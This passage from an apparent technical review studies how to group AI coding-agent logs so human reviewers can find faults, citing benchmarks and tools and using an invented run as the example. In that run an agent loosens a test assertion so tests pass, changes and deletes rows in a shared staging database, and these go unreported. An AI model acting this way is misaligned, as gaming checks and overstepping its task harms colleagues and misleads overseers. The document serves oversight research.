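Simpler changes can produce gains of similar size. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the hand-crafted logs and reminded the model of the instructions given to the human annotators, GPT-4o's accuracy in identifying the exact step rose from 6% to 24%. Part of CHIEF's improvement over the single prompt may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than the subtasks.

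### Newer models and doubtful labels

Newer models do much better, even without any grouping. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked models to find the failing step in the hand-crafted logs. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found the exact step in 39.29% of them and the responsible agent in 78.57%. Opus 5 scored 35.71% and 82.14%. These results are above CHIEF's, but they aren't directly comparable, because CHIEF used an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the newer study's percentages fit a sample of 28 logs, about half the set. Still, they suggest that the value of grouping should be tested again with each generation of models.

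Some of the marked errors are doubtful. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and found the human labels uncertain in 14, often because the agents had made several attempts with different mistakes. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of clear cases and 7% of uncertain ones. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer collection, Who&When Pro, with more certain labels. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause.

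A log can also lack the evidence needed to find the fault, and grouping its actions cannot supply that evidence. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's logs. They collected 220 failures with fuller records. An agent that could search those records found the exact step at fault in 30% of cases, but in only 17% when the researchers withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

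Who&When is also of limited use to reviewers because it covers only errors that made a task fail. The migration in the invented run did not prevent the agent from opening its pull request, so someone looking for the cause of a failure would have no reason to flag it.

### Grouping behaviour by task

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find decisions the user should know about, whether or not the run failed. This is closer to the problem a reviewer faces. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. Two concern mismatches between a program's code and its written requirements. The third, FeedbackTrace, uses logs from SWE-chat in which a user eventually objected to something the agent had done. The researchers cut each log off before the objection, and a language model has to name the decision that most needs the user's confirmation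 and cite one or two log entries as evidence.

The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph method groups the log using fixed rules and no language model. It first splits the log into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. It then combines a user's demand, the agent's actions and its response into a "behavior". It groups behaviors from the same task into one "task scope", in their original order, and adds links where one task refers to another.

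The rules rely on explicit links in the log, so reviewers can trace each group back to recorded evidence. But a task scope can be much larger than a subgoal. The developer in the invented run makes a single request, so all 24 actions might fall into one scope. The method is therefore better suited to separating the tasks in a long session than the subgoals within one task.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on FeedbackTrace with the original log and with the grouped version. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the arrows show the change from the original log to the grouped one:

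| Model | Named the right decision | Evidence supported it | Cited a correct log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.460 → 0.485 | 0.545 → 0.560 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.588 → 0.565 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.533 → 0.585 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.450 → 0.573 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.415 → 0.480 | 0.453 → 0.550 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
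| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.345 → 0.365 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.518 → 0.598 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.463 → 0.560 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

Of the 24 scores, 22 rose and two fell slightly, both for GPT-5.6 Terra. Two language models assigned the scores in the first two columns. The last column depends only on whether the cited entries match the reference, and every model improved on it, by 3 to 12 sessions out of 100.

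The gains were largest in long logs. Across three of the models, the average share of sessions with a correct citation rose by 10.8 percentage points in the longest third of the logs. In shorter logs, grouping sometimes made a model slightly worse.

The task scopes seem to matter as well as the smaller units. When Sun and colleagues removed the scopes and their links and presented the behaviors as a flat list, GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3 cited correct entries less often than with the original log. Splitting a log into units can make it harder to use if the reader can no longer tell which task each unit belongs to.

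A separate test measured false alarms, using 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. With grouping, GLM-5.3 raised false alarms in 16% of the sessions without such a decision, down from 36%, and found slightly more of the real cases. GPT-5.6 Luna still raised false alarms in 84% of those sessions with grouping, so a person would have almost as much to check as before.

### From a model reader to a person

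All these tests used language models as readers. A model usually receives the labels and contents together, but a person may never open a group whose label sounds routine. A vague label could therefore hurt a person's review more than a model's.

These tasks also differ from a reviewer's. Every log in Who&When contains a decisive error, and every session in the main FeedbackTrace test contains a decision to report, but a reviewer has to decide whether there is anything to find. A neat display might encourage reviewers to stop looking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

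People could also benefit more than models do from having related actions grouped together, because people tire and find it hard to remember distant log entries. The model results are a reason to try these groupings with reviewers, but they don't establish whether reviewers will benefit or by how much.

### Checking a generated grouping

A designer can at least make sure that a generated grouping represents the log faithfully. Suppose a language model returns these groups for the invented run:

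| Label | Actions |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | 1–4 |
| Correct the parser and install packages | 5–9 |
| Connect the tests to a database | 9–13 |
| Verify the fix | 14–18 |
| Clean up and open the pull request | 19–23 |

The group sizes add up to the correct total of 24, but action 9 appears twice and action 24 is missing. A program should therefore check coverage by looking for each action number rather than adding up the sizes. If the designer allows overlapping groups, the program can accept the repeated action but should still report the missing one.

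The program can also check that the action numbers increase within each group and that every entry matches the log exactly.

Labels need a different check, because a grouping can cover every action in the right order and still describe the actions wrongly. The designer can require the model to cite action numbers for each claim in a label. Sun and colleagues applied a useful rule when they wrote the reference answers for FeedbackTrace. To claim that the agent completed something, they needed a tool result showing that it succeeded, not just an announcement that the agent was about to do it.

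Under this rule, the label "verify the fix" could pass by citing the passing tests at actions 15 and 18, even though the group also contains the edit that loosened the assertion. The program therefore also needs to list every action that changed something and that no label cites. In this group, it would list the edits at actions 14 and 17, which would give the reviewer a reason to open both.

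## Grouping by time: cutting a run into phases

Grouping by time requires only a rule for where to cut the run, whereas grouping by subgoal requires software to infer what each action was for. The simplest rules cut after a set number of actions or a long enough pause. More complex rules cut where the agent's work changes, which is also where people tend to mark boundaries between events.

### Equal blocks

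The easiest method is to cut after a fixed number of log entries. But a log usually has one entry for a tool call and another for its result, so a cut can separate them. The invented run's 24 actions would produce 48 entries. With blocks of 15 entries, the first block would end with the command to install packages (action 8), and its result would be in the next block. The third cut would separate the call that opens the pull request (action 23) from its result.

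The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, uses a safe-split rule to prevent such cuts. A cut is safe after a tool's result or when a new user message arrives, and unsafe while a call is waiting for its result. The designer sets a minimum and a maximum block length. Once a block reaches the minimum, the software cuts at the first safe point, or at the maximum if no safe point comes first.

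With a minimum of 15 entries and a maximum of 20, the rule would cut the invented run after entries 16 and 32, which are the results of actions 8 and 16. If an agent starts many calls at once and none has returned when the block reaches the maximum, the rule still cuts there and separates the calls from their results. A display for people could let the block exceed the maximum instead.

The team needed blocks because long logs did not fit into the language model that was rating them as training data. The model received each block with a summary of what had happened before it. Such summaries could also help people who read one block at a time. For example, the block that starts at action 17 could begin with a note that the agent has already changed the staging database and loosened a test.

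The two cuts divide the invented run into thirds:

| Actions | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | Read the code, made a first fix and installed a package |
| 9–16 | Connected to the staging database, ran the migration, got the tests to pass and reread the parser |
| 17–24 | Edited the parser again, deleted rows from the database and handed over the work |

The middle block shows the main strength of time order. The failing test run (action 13), the loosened assertion (14) and the passing run (15) are next to each other, so a reviewer can see why the agent changed the test. The subgoal grouping hid this reason by putting the failing run in "get the tests running" and the other two actions in "make the tests pass".

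Whether equal blocks keep evidence together depends partly on where the cuts fall. If two actions are d places apart and each block has k actions, randomly placed cuts will separate them with probability d/k, or always if d is at least k. Actions 13 and 15 are two places apart, so blocks of eight would separate them a quarter of the time. The migration (12) and the deletion (19) are seven places apart, so the same blocks would separate them seven times out of eight. Here the migration and deletion are in different blocks, just as they were in different subgoal groups. Grouping by time therefore suits faults whose evidence is close together in the log.

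Equal blocks also have no natural label. "Actions 9–16" is accurate but gives a reviewer no reason to open the block, and someone had to read the actions to write the descriptions in the table. The cuts can also interrupt a piece of work. For example, the cut after action 16 separates reading parser.py from editing it.

### Pauses and user messages

A designer could instead cut the run wherever the agent paused for longer than, say, 30 seconds. The software should measure each pause from one result to the next call, or every slow command will look like a pause. Installing packages, for example, can take several minutes without any change in what the agent is doing.

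Even a real pause doesn't necessarily mean that the agent then started something new. The model may have been writing a long passage of reasoning, or the agent may have been waiting for a person to approve a command. A display can show timing without using it to divide the run. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a display for coding agents that draws each action as a node and makes slower actions larger.

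User messages are a more reliable place to cut, because a new message often brings a new task. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a segment as everything from a user's message to the agent's signal that it has finished. The paper divides 38,241 real conversations into 151,837 segments, about four per conversation. It also uses changes in the agent's tools and context resets, where the harness condenses the earlier conversation, to find the boundaries. Context resets are worth marking for reviewers too, since the agent may lose details of the user's instructions then.

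This rule cannot divide a run that follows a single request, so it would put all 24 actions of the invented run in one segment. It works better as the top level of a display for long sessions. VibeTrace uses it this way, with a separate tab for each request.

### Cutting where the kind of work changes

To divide the work within one request, software can classify each action and cut where the class changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, developed a method called Graphectory that does this for agents repairing software. It has three phases: localization (finding the fault), patching (changing the code) and validation (checking the change). The software applies these rules in order:

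1. If a tool belongs to only one phase, use that phase.
2. If the agent creates or edits a file, the action is patching, unless the file is a test. Work on a test file is localization before the first patch and validation after it.
3. If the agent reads or searches files, the action is localization, unless the file is a test and the agent has already made a patch. In that case it is validation.
4. If the agent runs Python or the testing tool pytest, the action is localization before the first patch and validation after it.
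5. Label anything else "general".

The same test command can therefore get either of two labels, depending on when it runs. Running it before the agent has changed any code helps the agent find the fault, and running it afterwards checks the fix. Two of the researchers and GPT-5 separately assigned phases to each type of action. The two researchers then settled the disagreements and turned the results into rules.

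Jyu and colleagues' viewer colours actions by phase and shows a repeated command as a single node, so one node can have two colours. In the invented run, the "run the tests" node would have the localization colour for action 4 and the validation colour for the other five test runs.

The software then shortens the labels to a string. It writes L, P or V for each action, leaves out general actions, and replaces repeated letters with one letter and a count, a technique called run-length encoding. Liu and colleagues give the example of two agents that repaired the same fault in Django, a web framework. One took 15 steps:

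- four steps to find the fault and one to write a test that reproduced it (L5)
- five edits, two of which failed (P5)
- another look at the code (L)
- one more edit (P)
- one test run (V)
- two steps to submit the patch, which are general

The string is L5P5LPV. The other agent's string is L6P. Both repairs worked and the patches were almost the same, but the second string has no V because the second agent never tested its patch. A phase string can reveal a missing step if the run has no other step of that kind.

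### The invented run as a phase string

Applying the rules to the invented run requires some assumptions about the agent's commands. If it read and edited files with ordinary file tools and ran the tests with pytest, the labels would be:

| Actions | What the agent did | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Read the issue, the parser and the test, then ran the tests | L |
| 5 | Edited parser.py | P |
| 6 | Ran the tests | V |
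| 7 | Edited requirements.txt | P |
| 8 | Installed packages | General |
| 9 | Ran the tests | V |
| 10 | Read staging.env | L |
| 11 | Edited staging.env | P |
| 12 | Ran the migration | General |
| 13–15 | Ran the tests, loosened the assertion, ran the tests | V |
| 16 | Read parser.py | L |
| 17 | Edited parser.py | P |
| 18 | Ran the tests | V |
| 19 | Deleted rows from the database | General |
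| 20 | Restored staging.env | P |
| 21–24 | Committed, pushed, opened the pull request, posted to the channel | General |

The string is L4PVPVLPV3LPVP. It leaves out seven actions, including the migration (12), the deletion (19) and the post to the team channel (24). If the agent had posted a password to the channel, the string would be the same. Liu and colleagues wrote the rules to study how agents repair code, so it is reasonable to leave these actions out, but a reviewer also needs to know about changes to things that other people use.

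A database action's label can also depend on how the agent carried it out. Many projects run migrations through a Python script, and under rule 4 any Python command after the first patch counts as validation. The migration would then be grouped with the test runs in a phase that looks like harmless checks.

That phase already contains the loosened assertion. Editing a test file after a patch counts as validation, whether the agent adds a stricter test or weakens an existing one, so the label correctly identifies the kind of work but doesn't show the fault. A reviewer could still find it by opening V3, because the phase contains the failing run, the edit and the passing run in order.

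Liu and colleagues let users change the table of tools and phases, so a designer could add a letter, such as E, for actions that affect something outside the project. The string would become L4PVPVLPEV3LPVEPE3. The two single Es would be the migration and the deletion, and the final E3 would be pushing the change, opening the pull request and posting to the channel.

Even without the extra letter, the original string has 12 phases for 17 actions, which is too many for a display meant to save reading. Liu and colleagues shorten repeated patterns with brackets, which could also be used to form larger groups. Without the counts, the string becomes L(PV)²(LPV)²P. A designer could treat each pattern that ends in V as one attempt to get the code working. The attempts would be actions 5–6, 7–9, 10–15 and 16–18, between the initial investigation (1–4) and the clean-up and delivery (19–24). The third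 attempt would contain both the migration and the loosened assertion.

### Phase strings from 4,000 coding runs

Liu and colleagues gave 500 real software faults to eight combinations of harness and model, making 4,000 runs. The average run had 8.39 phases and the longest had 188. Most runs started with localization. OpenHands usually stayed in that phase longer than SWE-agent, probably because its instructions were more detailed.

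Successful runs almost always ended with validation, while failed ones often ended with localization or patching. The invented run would look like a failure by this measure because restoring staging.env at action 20 counts as patching. If the agent had restored the file with a version-control command, the action would have counted as general and the string would have ended in V. The string's last letter is therefore weak evidence of whether a single run succeeded.

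The researchers also looked for sequences that at least 30% of comparable runs shared. When agents solved easy tasks, the sequence was often localization, patching, then validation (LPV). Failed runs tended to be more repetitive. When SWE-agent failed hard tasks with the model Devstral, the most common pattern was three localization actions followed by four rounds of patching and validation.

But some successes and failures had the same pattern. With DeepSeek-R1, SWE-agent's most common sequence on easy tasks was LPV whether or not it solved them. With DeepSeek-V3, OpenHands had the pattern L2PV for both successes and failures on tasks of medium difficulty. A reviewer can therefore use the sequence to check that the agent did each kind of work, but not whether it did the work well.

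Other measures, such as the number of distinct actions and repeated loops, distinguished successful runs from failed ones for most models but not for Claude Sonnet 4. That model tested its patches several times even when they were correct, so its successful runs were also long. These measures may be less useful for current agents, because Claude Sonnet 4 was among the strongest of the four models and all four are old by late 2026.

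Phase strings may be more useful while an agent is still working. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that updated the string after each action. It warned the agent if a phase went on too long or the agent kept repeating itself, and it could block a patch the agent tried to submit without validation. On runs with such problems, the monitor raised the rate of successful repairs by 6.9% to 23.5%, depending on the model.

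### Phases in the traces of ordinary programs

Programmers had to make sense of very long logs well before AI agents existed. An execution trace, which records the calls between parts of a running program, can grow by a gigabyte every two seconds. *Constructing Object Groups Corresponding to Concepts for Recovery of a Summarized Sequence Diagram* (2020) lists phase detection as an effective way to shorten the diagrams that programmers draw from traces.

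*Trace Abstraction Framework and Techniques* (Pirzadeh, 2012) describes an early method used in Reiss's tool Jive. Jive counts the activity in each short interval and marks a new phase when the counts differ enough from those for the last few intervals. It then compares the new phase with earlier ones to see whether the program has returned to something it was doing before. Pirzadeh objects that the results depend heavily on settings such as interval length, and that the user gets statistics instead of a description of each phase.

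*Feature-level Phase Detection for Execution Trace Using Object Cache* (Watanabe, Ishio and Inoue, 2008) describes a way to detect phases from changes in the objects (bundles of data and code) a program uses. A program typically creates many objects for a task and discards them afterwards. The software keeps a short list of recently used objects, and a burst of new ones suggests a new phase. The researchers tested this on an industrial web application whose phases developers had marked by hand. When the method divided a trace into ten phases, an average of eight were correct. The phases covered 93% of the main features, such as logging in, but only 48% of the smaller tasks within them.

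For an agent, the list could contain recently used resources. In the invented run, the agent starts using requirements.txt, staging.env and the staging database between actions 7 and 12, which would suggest a new phase just as the agent moves away from the code. The result would depend on the length of the list. The return to the database at action 19 would count as new if the list held two resources, but not if it held three.

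Pirzadeh's own method is inspired by how people see shapes. It moves calls closer together along the trace if they are similar or continue a steady pattern, then looks for dense clusters. It can divide the resulting phases into smaller ones. To describe a phase, it gives more weight to events that are frequent there and rare elsewhere.

The same weighting could suggest labels for equal blocks. A common formula is:

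weight = times the item appears in the block × ln(number of blocks ÷ number of blocks that contain it)

With the invented run split into thirds, parser.py has a weight of 0 because it appears in all three. The highest weights in the middle third are 0.81 for staging.env and 0.41 each for the staging database and test_dates.py. A label listing those three would point to both faults. In the last third, the project's history, the shared copy, the pull request and the team channel each have a weight of 1.10, while the database has 0.41. A four-item label would leave out the database, even though the agent deleted rows from it.

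There is some evidence that seeing a trace helps programmers, but less evidence that seeing its phases does. In *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization*, Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen gave 34 people eight tasks about an unfamiliar program. Most were researchers or students, and six worked in industry. Half had only Eclipse, a standard programming environment. The others also had Extravis, which shows a diagram of how the program's parts are connected alongside a view of the whole trace in time order, where phases stand out as visual patterns.

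On the first six tasks, the Extravis group took 22% less time and scored 43% higher, averaging 17.9 points out of 24 compared with 12.5 for the control group. The researchers excluded the last two tasks because some participants ran out of time. The control group did not have the traces, so the gain could come from the extra information, the diagram or the time-ordered view.

The results for individual tasks suggest that phases were not the main reason. The two groups did about equally well at naming the main stages of a run. The largest gains were on tasks about the exact calls between two parts of the program. The Extravis group did worse on one of the excluded tasks, which asked how the program handles its warnings. Cornelissen and colleagues suggest that these participants did not know what to look for in the trace, because the question gave no clear starting point. A reviewer who opens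 an agent's log without a particular fault in mind may have the same difficulty.

### Agents that work in parallel

A single timeline becomes confusing when several agents work at once. If a second agent had been updating the project's documentation during the invented run, its edits could have fallen between actions 13, 14 and 15 in a log sorted by time, breaking up the sequence that shows why the first agent loosened the assertion. Graphectory's rules could also mislabel actions in the combined log. Once one agent had made a patch, the other's test runs would count as validation, even if that agent was still looking for a fault.

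A display can avoid both problems by giving each agent its own lane and finding phases in each lane separately. VibeTrace similarly shows a card for each subtask or sub-agent (an agent that another agent started) within a request's tab, and draws parallel work as separate branches.

Yan and colleagues describe a developer who asked for a comparison of two interface designs as a web page. Two sub-agents investigated the designs in parallel, and the second branch had three errors marked in red. The developer opened them and found that the first was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm. The other two occurred because the sub-agent had no tool for writing files. It could not save its notes, and the web page was never finished. In a combined timeline, the developer would first have had to work out which agent each error came from.

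In an experiment with VibeTrace, 20 people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done and what had gone wrong. They saw five extracts in VibeTrace and five as ordinary terminal logs. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs, and took 44.0 seconds per question instead of 99.7. The experiment compared complete displays, so the icons and red error marks may have contributed as much to the gain as the branches did. Participants also knew from each question what to look for.

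Separate lanes can hide how agents affect each other. If the second agent had been running its own tests on the staging database, the migration at action 12 could have made them fail, and the cause and the failure would be in different lanes. Watanabe and colleagues faced a similar choice with programs that do several things at once. Their method can look for phases in each strand of activity or in all of them together, and they tested the combined version. A review display could keep the lanes separate but align them by time, so that a reviewer who finds the failed tests can see what the other agent was doing at that moment.

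## Combining groupings and choosing how many levels to show

A reviewer of the invented run has to connect the migration at action 12 with the deletion at action 19 and understand why the agent loosened the assertion at action 14. Grouping by resource helps connect the two database actions, and time order helps explain the assertion, so a display that helps with both needs more than one basis for grouping. Its designer has to decide how to combine them and how many levels of labels a reviewer should go through before reaching the actions.

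### What it costs to find each fault

One way to compare groupings is to count the actions a reviewer has to open. The five subgoal groups and the thirds of time are the same as before. For resources, suppose that the display puts each action under the main thing it read or changed:

| Resource | Actions |
|---|---|
| parser.py | 2, 5, 16, 17 |
| test_dates.py | 3, 14 |
| Test runs | 4, 6, 9, 13, 15, 18 |
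| Packages | 7, 8 |
| staging.env | 10, 11, 20 |
| Staging database | 12, 19 |
| Issue, commits and messages | 1, 21–24 |

Test runs have their own group because each one uses several resources at once. The numbers of actions to open are:

| What the reviewer wants to see | Subgoals | Thirds of time | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes to the database (12 and 19) | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Why the agent loosened the assertion (13–15) | 10 | 8 | 8 |

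For the database, grouping by resource leaves the reviewer far fewer actions to open. There are two, but there would be five if the group also included the test runs that used the database. For the assertion, the number of actions to open is similar under each grouping, but only the middle third of the run shows actions 13, 14 and 15 together in order. The subgoal groups split them up, and so do the resource groups, which separate the edit from both test runs. Merging test_dates.py and the test runs into one "tests" group would put the three actions side by side again, because the agent did nothing else in between.

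These counts are for a reviewer who knows which groups to open. A reviewer with no reason to suspect the database may never open its group, however small. Someone who opens every group reads all 24 actions under any grouping.

### One hierarchy or two views

A designer can put a second basis for grouping inside the first, and the one on top determines which faults are easy to find. With resources inside subgoals, opening "Get the tests running" would show four smaller groups: test runs (6, 9, 13), packages (7, 8), staging.env (10, 11) and the staging database (12). The reviewer would see the word "database" after one click instead of after reading several actions. But the deletion would still be under "clean up and hand over", so finding both changes would mean opening two large groups. With subgoals inside resources, both changes would be under one label, but the work of getting the tests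 running would be spread over four.

Sun and colleagues tested whether both levels of such a hierarchy are useful, though their readers were language models. Their method puts behaviors inside task scopes. When they removed the behaviors and listed the separate pieces of evidence under each task, GPT-5.6 Luna cited a correct log entry in 4 fewer sessions out of 100, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each did so in 12 fewer. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 then did worse than with the original log. Removing the task scopes also lowered the scores, so both levels seem to help.

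The alternative is to show each grouping in a separate view of the same actions. Braintrust, which makes software for inspecting AI systems, lets users view the same log as a nested hierarchy, a chronological conversation or a timeline. AgentGUI, by Zhao and colleagues, has separate tabs for an agent's activity, the time it spent and its files. *Log Viewer*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's software for examining test runs, describes one tab for messages and another for extra details, such as the web addresses that a search tool visited.

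With separate views, reviewers can use each grouping for what it shows best, but they have to know when to switch and then find the same place in the new view. Someone who finds the migration in a database view should be able to click on it and go to action 12 in the time view, with action 11 above it. Laminar, another tool for inspecting logs, has a small map of the run that follows the same time cursor as the main view. It also lets teams build custom views by filtering the log, so they could add a resource view if the log contains the necessary details.

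### Subgoals as rows and resources as columns

A table shows both bases at once. Each action goes in the cell where its subgoal meets its resource:

| Subgoal | parser.py | test_dates.py | Test runs | Packages | staging.env | Staging database | Issue, commits and messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | | 1 |
| Correct the parser | 5, 16, 17 | | 18 | | | | |
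| Get the tests running | | | 6, 9, 13 | 7, 8 | 10, 11 | **12** | |
| Make the tests pass | | 14 | 15 | | | | |
| Clean up and hand over | | | | | 20 | 19 | 21–24 |

The migration is the only action in the cell where "get the tests running" meets "staging database". A reviewer can notice that preparing the tests involved something the whole team uses, even without suspecting the database beforehand. The deletion is two rows below, in the same column.

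The table also helps reviewers spot the loosened assertion. In the row "make the tests pass", the cell for test_dates.py contains an action and the cell for parser.py is empty, so the agent got the tests to pass by changing the test rather than the code.

In this design, reviewers open only two actions to see both database changes and five to see actions 13 to 15. However, they also have to read 12 row and column headings, and actions 13 to 15 are in three different cells. If each heading counts as one item, reviewers have to read 17 items to understand the assertion using the table, and 11 using the view that divides the run into thirds by time. A table is good for noticing that something is odd, but a time view is better for working out how it happened.

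Tables also grow quickly. A table with 12 subgoals and 60 resources has 720 cells, and a run of 400 actions would leave at least 320 empty if each action appeared once. The designer then has to merge columns, which can hide a fault again. Merging packages, staging.env and the staging database into "test environment" would put the migration in a cell with four other actions. It is safer to merge project files, which version control can usually restore, and to keep a separate column for each resource that other people use.

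The table limits the harm done by a wrong guess about an action's purpose. If software assigned the migration to "correct the parser", the migration would be in the wrong row but still in the database column.

### How many actions to put in a group

Small groups give a reviewer many labels to read, and large groups give the reviewer many irrelevant actions. Suppose that a run has N actions in equal groups of g, and that the reviewer reads every label and then opens k groups:

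reading cost = N/g + kg

A reviewer who opens k groups in a run of N actions reads the fewest items when the number of group labels equals the number of actions in the opened groups, which happens at a group size of g = √(N/k). For a run of 400 actions in which the reviewer opens four groups, the best size is √100, or 10. The reviewer then reads 40 labels and 40 actions, 80 items in all. The exact size isn't critical, since groups of 5 or 20 would both bring the total to 100.

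The formula treats reading a label and reading an action as equal work. If an action takes four times as long to read as a label, the best group size in this example falls from 10 to 5.

When groups are uneven, a reviewer may have to read much more than an estimate based on the average group size. Suppose that the 400 actions are still in 40 groups, but one group has 205 actions and the rest have five each. The average size is still 10, but a reviewer who has to open the large group and three others reads 260 items. The invented run has a smaller version of this problem. Two subgoal groups of average size would contain 9.6 actions in total, but the two with the database changes contain 14. An action is more likely to be in a large group than a small one, so a designer should divide the largest groups first.

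The formula also assumes that the reviewer can tell from the labels which groups to open. A reviewer who can't, and opens all 40 groups, reads 440 items, which is more than reading the log without any grouping. A label that makes a fault sound routine is worse, because the reviewer skips that group and misses the fault, while the formula still gives a low item count for the review.

Finally, an action may make sense only with context from another group. If the reviewer has to open one more group for each of the four, the number of items to read rises from 80 to 120 with groups of 10. The best group size under the formula would then be about seven, but smaller groups would separate even more actions from their context. It is better to show the actions just before and just after a group whenever the reviewer opens it, which adds at most eight items for four groups. In the invented run, the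 failing test at action 13 would then appear directly above the loosened assertion.

### When a third level pays

The display so far has two levels, labels and actions. A third level puts the groups inside larger groups. For example, a designer could arrange 400 actions as 16 large groups, each containing five small groups of five actions. If the four relevant small groups are in four different large groups, the reviewer reads 16 labels at the top, 20 labels inside the large groups and 20 actions. The total is 56 items, compared with 80 in the two-level display.

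With the best group sizes, two levels cost 2√(Nk) and three levels cost 3∛(Nk²). For a reviewer who needs four small groups, the costs are:

| Actions in the run | Two levels | Three levels | Items saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 400 | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| 4,000 | 253 | 120 | 133 |

By this measure, a third level saves reading once N is more than about 11 times k, or 46 actions in this case. But the reviewer then has to open eight groups instead of four, and each opening takes a click and a decision. At 100 actions, the third level is worthwhile only if each extra opening takes no more effort than reading about one item. That limit rises to about six items at 400 actions and about 33 at 4,000.

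Another layer of labels also gives the reviewer another chance to miss the fault. If a reviewer picks the right label 90% of the time at each layer, they will reach the fault in 90% of cases with one layer but only 81% with two. A second layer is therefore hard to justify if it only saves 24 items.

A third level therefore makes most sense when a run has at least several hundred actions and its top-level boundaries are events that the log records exactly, such as a new user message or the start of a sub-agent. Few single requests lead to that many actions, but a whole session can.

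### Summaries built from summaries

Software can label a large group using the labels of the smaller groups inside it, without rereading every action. Anthropic has used a similar method to look for people misusing its models. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model first summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world outcome. A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and reports on the overall pattern.

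The upper level can reveal things that no single interaction shows. For example, a single request to click a button on a website could be ordinary testing or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers with fake clicks.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the lower-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful. At that accuracy rate, a report built from 200 summaries would still include about eight that were not accurate enough.

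The quality of the upper-level reports was harder to measure. Each report cites representative interactions. When staff agreed that a report indicated a possible violation, they read those interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable. However, this procedure mainly tests reports that indicate a possible violation, because staff would have had little reason to look further if a report left out a harm.

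A person reviewing an agent run could use the same procedure, opening the actions that a label cites and a few at random. The random actions are useful for checking the labels in general but are unlikely to reveal a single rare fault, because a sample of 10 from 400 actions has a 2.5% chance of including any particular action.

### How current tools nest actions

Several tools for inspecting agent runs use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a record made of spans, each covering one piece of work. Every span except the first has the ID of one parent, so the spans form a single hierarchy. A second basis for grouping has to be recorded elsewhere, such as in a span's attributes, which are named values that developers can add. An attribute can contain a list, so the span for a test run could list three resources. Spans can also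 have links to other spans, which imply that one span led to the other. A link could connect the pull request at action 23 with the loosened assertion at action 14.

In practice, an action's recorded parent is usually the operation that started it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, each user prompt starts a top-level span, and model requests and tool calls are its children. Each tool call has two children, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. The invented run has only one prompt, so all 24 actions would be under a single parent, and none of the hierarchy's levels would divide them into groups. The hierarchy is more useful when an agent delegates work, because a sub-agent's actions are grouped under the tool call that started the sub-agent.

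Claude Code also leaves the details of tool inputs out of these spans by default, so the spans may not show which file or command was involved. A team that wants to group actions by resource has to turn these details on. A separate Anthropic guide describes a feature that could help when a command doesn't name the resources it uses. If a program the agent runs produces its own spans, those spans nest under the action that ran it. A test program set up this way could record its use of the staging database under action 13.

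OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a standard still in development, lists attributes such as the agent's name, the model and the conversation, but none for the purpose of the work, such as a subgoal. Honeycomb, a monitoring service, uses these attributes to identify agents in its timeline and asks developers to give each agent a unique name.

Tools also differ in what they show first. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a document about the coding agent Qwen Code, says that Claude Code starts with compact output and treats the detailed view as temporary. Qwen Code starts with the detailed view and remembers the user's choice. Remembering the choice is convenient, but a reviewer who chose the compact view for a harmless run would get it again for a risky one.

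### Labels that name the change and the result

Compact displays need informative labels. The description of claude-devtools, an independent viewer for Claude Code's logs, criticizes labels such as "Edited 2 files" for not naming the files. Its developers are promoting an alternative, but the problem also appears in the invented run, where "Edited 2 files" would describe actions 5 and 14 without showing whether the second file was more code or the test that checks the first.

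In *TraceView*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked five researchers about a display in which each step opens to show the agent's thought, action and result. The participants wanted short summaries instead of codes such as "T0" and "A0". Their comments suggested that short previews sometimes lacked context and long ones were hard to scan.

A label therefore has to leave things out, and the agent's intention is a better candidate than the effects of its actions. These labels give the resource that changed and the result:

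| Intention only | Change and result |
|---|---|
| Get the tests running | Changed the structure of the shared staging database and installed a package; tests run, two fail |
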